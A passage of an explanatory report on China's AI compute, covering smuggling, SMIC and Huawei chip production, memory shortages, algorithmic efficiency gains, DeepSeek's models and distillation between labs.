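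Export controls cannot keep China from a capability for long if it needs only a few hundred chips. If the chips cost what Chinese universities paid, the 50 shipments C4ADS found would contain roughly 440 chips, and an agency that has trouble locating 50,000 chips is unlikely to stop every batch of a few hundred. Denying China a capability that needs 100,000 chips in one place is more realistic, because smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers and a foreign data center of that size now needs a licence to serve a Chinese developer.

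## How fast can China make its own AI chips?

China gets its AI compute from legal imports, smuggled chips, rented chips and its own factories. The factories matter most to whether an American lead can last, because the US government cannot refuse a licence for a chip that China makes itself. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power that year as Nvidia. Huawei will probably stay far behind through 2030, but a Chinese developer can have enough chips to train a strong model long before Huawei matches Nvidia.

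### How SMIC prints fine circuits without EUV

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes a growing share of them. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it uses immersion DUV machines, the most advanced of the older generation. One exposure on such a machine can print 28-nanometer-class circuits, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Chipmakers use these numbers to name generations of technology, so no part of a "7-nanometer" chip has to measure 7 nanometers.

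SMIC gets finer lines by repeated patterning. The machine prints parallel ridges 128 nanometers apart. The factory coats the ridges with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on their sides, and removes the ridges. This leaves two thin walls in place of each ridge, which halves the spacing to 64 nanometers. A second round halves it again, to 32. For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip and concluded that SMIC had used this method in N+3, its newest process.

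SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, roughly as many as N6, an older TSMC process. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* reports that N+3 is well short of the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung. Huawei's chips also use more energy for the same work. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts, though part of that gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than the manufacturing process.

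Each round of patterning adds steps, and a small misalignment in any of them can ruin a circuit. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, lists larger dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits), lower yields and longer production times among the drawbacks. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reports that SMIC's yield at 7 nanometers was below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, though SMIC may have improved since then.

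Low yields are especially bad for AI chips because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimeters and an assumed yield of 70 percent. With the same density of defects, the yield of a larger die would be:

yield = 0.70^(area in square millimeters ÷ 137)

An 800-square-millimeter die would have a yield of only 12 percent. In 2025 Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. By this formula, the change would raise the yield of each die from about 18 to 35 percent, but it also leaves less silicon in each chip. Actual yields may be higher, because designers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts.

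Analysts disagree about whether SMIC's factories are a bottleneck. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, more than enough for the Ascends that Huawei could complete. But Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's advanced capacity a more immediate problem for China than chip design. Both views can be right, because SMIC could have enough capacity for Huawei but not for Huawei and its Chinese competitors together.

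### China's own lithography machines

SMIC still depends on ASML's DUV machines, and China is only starting to make replacements. Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology has delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, which chip factories are now testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make these machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. The first deliveries came sooner than that forecast might suggest, but it could still prove correct, since delivering five machines for testing is not commercial-scale production.

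EUV is much further away. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing its own EUV technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). That month the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype 15-watt light source. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts. If the mirrors pass about 2 percent of the light to the silicon, as ASML's do, a 15-watt source would deliver only 0.3 watts, and each exposure would take far too long for a factory.

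A light source is only one part of a lithography machine. James reports that a Chinese EUV prototype had made no chips by August 2026. For *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) interviewed South Korean experts who doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks China's announcements of progress may be meant partly to persuade Washington that its export restrictions are pointless. These experts may not be neutral, because South Korean chipmakers compete with Chinese ones. But Epoch AI also expects SMIC to have nothing better than a 5-nanometer-class process before 2030.

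### Why memory limits output

AI chips need fast memory as well as fast processors. Each Ascend 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the United States has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory, but they expected about 300,000 with the memory Chinese suppliers could provide.

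CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, had 9 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*). To make HBM, it also has to thin the memory dies, run electrical connections through them and stack them.

CXMT is beginning to make HBM3E, a type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Nvidia has used in recent chips. Only 20 to 30 percent of its output works, according to Reuters sources cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). The figure for South Korea's SK Hynix is around 70 percent, so CXMT has to make nearly three times as many chips to get each working one. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT expected to start limited production by the end of 2026, and mass production could follow in 2027, according to *CXMT reportedly begins risk production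 of HBM3E memory* (Tom's Hardware). *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume in November, though Huawei was shipping HBM from a supplier it would not name.

Huawei has partly worked around the HBM shortage by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to that in phones, and can read it at 1.6 terabytes per second. Huawei designed it for the first stage of answering a question, when the model processes the whole prompt at once and relies more on computing power than on memory. The 950DT can read its HBM at 4 terabytes per second, so it is better for writing the answer. Having two versions saves HBM for the stage that most needs it. The shortage has still raised costs, and Popa reports that Huawei and three other Chinese designers increased their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent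 in September 2026.

### Stockpiles and the chips TSMC made for a proxy

Much of Huawei's recent output relied on processor dies made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company. TSMC made the dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and engineers who examined Huawei's Ascend 910B found matching dies inside. Epoch AI calls Sophgo a shell company through which Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's wafers in 2024. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and said it followed the law, and that TSMC could face a fine of more than $1 billion.

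Huawei got about 2.9 million dies from TSMC through a proxy, according to SemiAnalysis, enough for 800,000 910Bs with one die each and 1.05 million 910Cs with two. These dies let Huawei ship about 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025 while SMIC was still learning to make them. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. TSMC now has to investigate its customers, so a new proxy would find it harder to place such an order.

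Huawei also had a large stock of foreign memory. Samsung sold China 11.4 million HBM stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the American controls and the date they took full effect. Sales by other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million.

Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei had enough of this stock left at the end of 2025 to make about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026. If Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, at 16 gigabytes each, it started with about 166 million gigabytes. By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. These needed roughly 122 million gigabytes, because about a fifth of chips fail during packaging. That would leave about 45 million gigabytes, enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses. Epoch also estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stock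 for another 150,000.

Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026, and Huawei can't replace it with a large legal purchase. Chips made with the stockpile account for more than a third of Huawei's computing power that year, so Huawei will have to replace that share in 2027 to keep its output from falling.

### From 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100e

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. It counted 750,000 950PRs, based on Huawei's reported shipping plan, and 430,000 910Cs from the stockpile. It added 240,000 950DTs with HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC, and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. The total is 1.5 million, the same number that the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship.

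The 950 can perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.51 H100e. The 910C does not support 8-bit calculations directly, so Epoch compares its 16-bit speed with that of the H100. Using the 910C speed given by Blablová and Rahman, the calculation is:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 |
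| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| All three Huawei chips | 1.5 million | 0.58 | 868,000 |
| Nvidia's AI chips | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Epoch's own total for the computing power of Huawei's chips is slightly higher, at 880,000 H100e, or 3.8 percent of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and its chips are on average nearly seven times as fast.

The estimate of smuggled memory is the weakest part of this count. Epoch inferred it from unusual increases in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative. The Reuters report on CXMT's yields also raises doubts about the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. But even if Huawei made none of those chips, its total would fall only to about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3 percent of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch's ranges, Huawei's share reaches only 6 percent.

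The comparison also leaves out other companies. Epoch assumes that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute, which would put the Chinese total near 1.1 million H100e. The American figure excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design.

### What Chinese memory alone could support

Huawei's output looks much smaller if it can use only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's model starts from SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei will get 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 but 65 percent in 2028, because other Chinese designers will want more. After allowing for faulty memory and the five months it takes to turn a wafer into a finished chip, the model puts Huawei's output at about 1 million H100e in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

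Two differences explain the gap, and Epoch multiplies them:

| | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

Even if Chinese memory makers meet their targets, Huawei's output could therefore be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's when measured in calculations, because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly. Epoch also compares memory bandwidth, which is probably a fairer measure for some inference, and by that measure Huawei reaches only 3.2 percent of Nvidia's total in 2028.

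The 1 percent figure slightly understates what China can make alone because it excludes Huawei's 950PR, whose slower memory could also come from CXMT. Including the 750,000 950PRs planned for 2026 would raise Huawei's domestic output that year from about 0.5 to 2.2 percent of Nvidia's. But Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no later chips with this memory.

### Packaging and software

Packaging is a relative strength for China because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Huawei will need that experience because it plans to quadruple the speed of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area, so most of the improvement will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. These chips will be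 riskier to make, since one bad connection can waste everything in a package.

TSMC is enlarging its packages too. By late 2028, Huawei's best chip should be roughly as fast as Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

Software is a bigger weakness. Huawei's programming system, CANN, is newer than Nvidia's CUDA, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Software also affects inference. SemiAnalysis found that the same Nvidia system produced nearly five times as much output with one program as with another, so poor software could waste much of the capacity of Huawei's hardware.

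China can probably get better software more easily than it can get EUV machines. Chinese developers who cannot buy enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and fix faults in CANN, and Huawei has released much of CANN's code so that they can. The Ascend 950 also supports a style of programming that CUDA uses, which should make it easier to move existing programs to Huawei's chips.

### What faster catch-up would require

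Some past estimates of Chinese output were too low. Blablová and Rahman cited reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, but Patel and colleagues later estimated shipments of 507,000 Ascends of all types. They expected Chinese memory to support only about 300,000 Ascends in 2026, and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI's figure for chips with memory that China could supply is 990,000, including the 950PR. Forecasters can miss workarounds, so it is reasonable to give Huawei some chance of beating the current estimates.

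China's memory production would have to improve enormously for Huawei to come close to Nvidia's output. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, but Nvidia would still produce about seven times as much even if its output stopped growing in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

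Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them, which Epoch considers its most competitive area. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. The SuperPoD's peak 8-bit speed equals that of about 25 racks of Nvidia's B300 chips. In an Nvidia rack, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed, but data crossing a SuperPoD may have to pass through several shared and possibly congested links. Huawei would need software that keeps the heaviest traffic between neighboring chips, and it has not published measurements showing how well its network performs. Larger systems may help Huawei use its chips better, but they do not increase the number it can make.

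Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, which could eventually reduce its dependence on printing finer circuits. The design, called LogicFolding, could nearly double the number of transistors in a given area. Huawei reports that partial stacking raised the density of its 2026 phone chip by 54 percent. Its first Ascend AI chip with this design is due in 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced layers in 2028.

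Huawei would have to make the method work on chips that are far larger and hotter than a phone's. At the defect rate in Epoch's phone example, both dies would work in about half of all pairs of phone dies, but in only 1 or 2 percent of pairs of 800-square-millimeter dies. Testing dies before joining them could avoid much of this waste, but the factory would still have to make enough good dies and bond them without damage. Many of the necessary bonding machines are outside American export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such machines, rose from 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

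A few models show that training on Chinese chips is possible. iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, was reportedly the first language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and a reasoning model, Spark X1, followed a year later. But Blablová and Rahman's data cover 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, and more than 90 percent of them used Western hardware. By mid-2025, Huawei's publicly disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips. To show that Huawei's Ascend chips can replace Nvidia's at the frontier, a developer would have to complete training runs on tens of thousands of them and produce a model that competes with the best.

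### Enough chips for a competitive model

The size of Huawei's Horinger data center provides a check on the production estimates. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data center. Huawei's chip output is a smaller percentage of Nvidia's, which makes sense because a company can concentrate scarce chips at one site. One data center cannot confirm a national total, but a country with plenty of AI chips would probably have built one closer in size to Colossus 2.

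A developer needs far fewer chips than Nvidia makes. Huawei's estimated 2026 output, 880,000 H100 equivalents, is more than the 600,000 that SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025 and about three quarters of what Anthropic was using. In principle, Beijing could give one developer enough of these chips to compete with an American lab as it was a year earlier.

In practice, Chinese companies will divide the chips among many developers and use a large share to serve customers. More than 40 percent of the computing power is in 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them a poor choice for training. The other Huawei chips total about 490,000 H100e by their specifications, but they deliver less in use because their software is weaker. Meanwhile, American developers are increasing their compute several-fold each year. The 1 million H100e that Huawei might make with Chinese HBM in 2028 would be less than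 Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025.

Chinese developers can still train strong models on domestic chips, as Blablová and Rahman conclude, but at a higher cost. The shortage will probably limit how many companies can afford such training, and how many people they can serve, more than it limits what China's best model can do.

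## Do more efficient algorithms make a lead in chips worth less?

Better algorithms let a country do more with the chips it has. They make it much harder to keep a rival from an AI capability indefinitely, because the capability requires fewer and fewer chips. But they do much less to shrink the leader's advantage, because the leader can usually run the same algorithms on more chips.

### Efficiency and effective compute

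Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given capability. Suppose a model took 900 chip-months to train with last year's methods and takes 300 with this year's. Efficiency has tripled, so a developer with 900 chip-months can now train a model that would have needed 2,700 a year ago. That larger figure is the developer's effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

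Despite the name, algorithmic efficiency usually includes better training data, since well-chosen text also lets a developer reach the same score with less compute.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute in the largest training runs grows about 11-fold a year. Each year, chips provide 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, developers spend 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms multiply effective compute by another 3. Export controls directly affect only the first two, which together account for a factor of 3.75.

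### How fast efficiency improves

The simplest way to measure progress in algorithms is to choose a test score and find the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date. If reaching the score took 10^24 operations one January and a quarter as many the next, efficiency rose fourfold in a year. But few models reach any one score, so a trend line fitted to them can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's article *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) mentions one fit that implied efficiency rose 30,000-fold a year.

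*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many tests on a single scale of ability, then fits one equation to many models at once. With compute held constant, ability rose by 0.297 points a year. Each 2.72-fold increase in compute raised it by 0.168 points. A year of better methods therefore raised ability as much as 1.77 of those increases, or about 6 times the compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known early estimate. It used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Eight months corresponds to a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. The paper's equation assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Ho, who also wrote the Epoch article, accepts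 a critic's point that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Newer estimates disagree even more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving by a factor of about 4 a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The highest serious estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an AI safety institute. It tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of ability and averages the trends. A commenter on its LessWrong version thought 60 was too high, but also thought 3 was too low because estimates based on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, leave out later training and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

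The lowest figures come from controlled experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public model designs and text datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data raised efficiency by a factor of 12 and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a similar rate with data and model size held fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) studies the cost of running models instead of training them, and finds that efficiency grew by a factor of about 3 a year after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

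| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public designs and data | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach | Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Training for a fixed accuracy in predicting text | 2.8 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model at a fixed score | 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training for a fixed ability across many tests | 6 times |
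| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including later stages | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each level of ability | 60 times |

Estimates of how fast algorithms become more efficient differ largely because they count different things. A country trying to match an older model can use new data, later training and a stronger model's outputs, so the broader estimates are more relevant to it. But those estimates may be too high, because developers can train a model to do well on the tests without making it equally good at real work. A reasonable guess is that a follower's efficiency grows 3- to 10-fold a year. With a tenth of the leader's compute, a follower would need about two years at the lower rate, or one at the higher, to reach the leader's present level through efficiency alone.

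### What each side gains

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance, which also helps developers who were already ahead. The distinction builds on an analysis of training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

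Suppose the leader has 1,000 units of compute and the follower has 100. With today's methods, a model that can break into ordinary company networks takes 200 units to train, and one that can break into well-defended military networks takes 2,500. Both countries then get the same threefold gain in efficiency:

| | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute before | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
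| Effective compute after | 3,000 | 300 | 10 to 1 |
| Can attack company networks | Before and after | Only after | |
| Can attack military networks | Only after | No | |

The follower has crossed the first threshold, so the leader can no longer keep that capability from it. But the leader has crossed the second threshold and can still run ten times as much AI as the follower.

The access effect can be very large. According to Pilz and colleagues, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because hardware also became cheaper. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governments would have to keep lowering any legal limit on training compute to keep covering equally dangerous models. If a single consumer chip were ever enough to train such a model, controlling compute would no longer work.

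The performance effect matters less where extra ability has little use. On the exam that Mertens and colleagues used, ten times more compute raises a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent, but a score of 95 percent to only about 98 percent. Once better methods raise the follower to 95 percent, a tenfold compute advantage makes very little difference on that exam, though it could still matter on harder tasks. Pilz and colleagues note that a slight edge can bring large rewards in direct contests, such as financial trading. The same is probably true of some military uses of AI.

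### Why the leader may gain more

The example assumes that both sides get the same efficiency gain. The rate that Ho and colleagues found implies a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of this gain by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for better data and a few other changes brought the total to about 76 times.

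They suggest that a few innovations save more compute at larger scales. The most important was the switch, beginning in 2017, from an older network called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. In their experiments, a Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach modest accuracy, and 29 times less to reach higher accuracy. Another innovation was a better rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Extending the trends to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total reduction in compute by a factor of 3,360. These two changes account for 88 percent of that reduction on a logarithmic scale.

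In these figures, the saving slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would get less than half the leader's saving. Measured by how much compute the old method would have needed, the leader's advantage would grow from tenfold to more than twentyfold. Once both use Transformers, the leader still has ten times the follower's Transformer compute, so this growth does not mean the gap keeps widening after the switch.

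Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that algorithms would have appeared to improve much less without growth in compute. A follower whose supply of chips stops growing should therefore expect slower progress from new methods than historical rates suggest. The follower may also have trouble discovering such methods, because they can look unremarkable in small experiments.

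Scale probably gives the leader some extra benefit from more efficient algorithms, but nobody has measured how much at today's frontier. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with up to about 10^18 operations and extrapolated the results to budgets more than 10,000 times larger. They did not run experiments on training data or reasoning models. Patel and Han think careful data selection may help small models more than large ones, which would favor the follower.

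### What DeepSeek did with fewer chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company making up for a shortage of chips with better methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments from this figure. The figure also doesn't include salaries or show what DeepSeek paid for its cluster of 2,048 chips.

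V3 was still unusually efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours to train on better chips, H100s, and performed no better. Much of V3's saving came from a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates from standard scaling laws that such a model should take about 2.5 million hours to train, close to the figure reported for V3. DeepSeek applied known scaling laws well, and American developers could do the same.

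Turning V3 into R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, cost a further $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that this step took 80 hours on 512 H800s, after preparatory work on A100s. At $2 per chip per hour, the 80 hours would cost only about $82,000, so the $294,000 probably includes other runs.

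Nvidia designed the H800 for China and could sell it there until the controls of October 2023, so DeepSeek's early success was partly a result of loose controls. American officials also said DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s bought after the ban, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek's chief executive did not think efficiency had overcome the chip restrictions. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money.

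DeepSeek has increased its training compute while also improving its methods. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute than the leading American models had, and says DeepSeek will use more. The larger version of V4, released in April 2026, uses 49 billion parameters at a time and learned from 33 trillion pieces of text, against 37 billion and 14.8 trillion for V3. A common formula estimates the operations in pretraining by multiplying these two numbers by six. It gives 3.3 × 10^24 for V3 and 9.7 × 10^24 for V4, roughly three times as many.

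*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, when handling a million tokens (short pieces of text), V4 needs only 27 percent as much calculation as V3.2 to produce the next token, and 10 percent as much memory for the text it has already read. Savings like these help a country with few chips serve more users. About five months later, in September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that a much smaller model performed about as well as the large V4 in the company's own tests, which compared the models before their final training. This is a clear example of the access effect.

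DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best American models by three to six months. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing center, put the lag at about eight months. CAISI's estimate is probably better for general ability, because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that developers had not seen. On one private programming test, V4 scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, though V4 was only six points behind on a well-known science exam. V4 was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

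It is unclear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports an American official's claim that DeepSeek used Nvidia's banned Blackwells. DeepSeek's report on V3 named the training chips, but its report on V4 does not, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Huawei says DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of the training, GDN Online reports. The official and Huawei could both be right if DeepSeek used different chips at different stages. If the official is right, V4 is partly evidence of how well smuggling works, and weaker evidence that algorithms can replace chips.

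More recent Chinese models have come closer to the frontier. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the blogger scaling01 wrote in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the American lead was less clear than before.

### How methods and abilities spread

A follower can read about better methods instead of inventing them. It can also study a published model, hire people who know the methods, or train on a stronger model's outputs.

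Developers once learned about each other's algorithms mainly through publication. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023. Even limited information can be enough for others to build a similar model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth as much compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

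Open-weight models spread abilities faster because users get a finished model without training anything. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). That overstates their share of all use, since most users of Anthropic's Claude, for example, don't access it through OpenRouter. Open release also helps the leader, because American developers can read DeepSeek's reports and apply its more efficient methods to far more chips.

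Researchers take knowledge with them when they join or leave the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Because of this higher pay, the leading companies probably gain more knowledge than they lose when researchers change jobs.

Distillation mainly helps the side that is behind. A developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. This can save a great deal of trial and error, but some ability is lost if the weaker model is too small. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent on a graduate-level science exam. Models trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion.

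Epoch judges that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs by several times, but probably not by ten times. Distillation alone cannot put a follower ahead, because someone has to build the stronger model first. The follower also needs its own large-scale practice runs to develop good reasoning, and enough chips to serve its users.

In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text, from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. When DeepSeek released V4, the American government told its embassies to raise its concerns with other governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*.

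DeepSeek had already answered a narrower charge in *Nature* in 2025. According to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*, DeepSeek said that R1 did not learn by copying other models' reasoning, though its base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. That reply does not cover DeepSeek's later models. But releasing a similar model quickly is, on its own, poor evidence of copying. Fast Company Middle East reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released a model similar to Anthropic's Opus within a week of Opus's release, with no suggestion that it had used Opus. A week is too short to train such a model from scratch, so Z.ai must have been working on it already.

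### Could the leader keep its gains?

A leading company can delay rivals by withholding its best model, which prevents them from distilling it, and by no longer publishing its methods. In Epoch's illustration, even a rival that learned a new method on the day of a release might need three months for a new training run. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new kind of training and others then work out what it did, and concludes that "Nothing stays secret forever". Withholding a model also means giving up sales, which a company paying for large data centers may be unable to afford for long.

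AI systems that do AI research could give the leader a more lasting advantage, because more chips would mean more automated researchers. A country with ten times its rival's compute could run ten times as many copies, and each discovery would make the next copies better or able to run on less compute. Rivals could still copy the discoveries, but the leader might be much further ahead by the time they did.

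Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines whether such research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. In this model, AI has to take over new research tasks fast enough, and it also has to become more efficient at the tasks it already does. The second condition depends on a ratio:

return on research = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort

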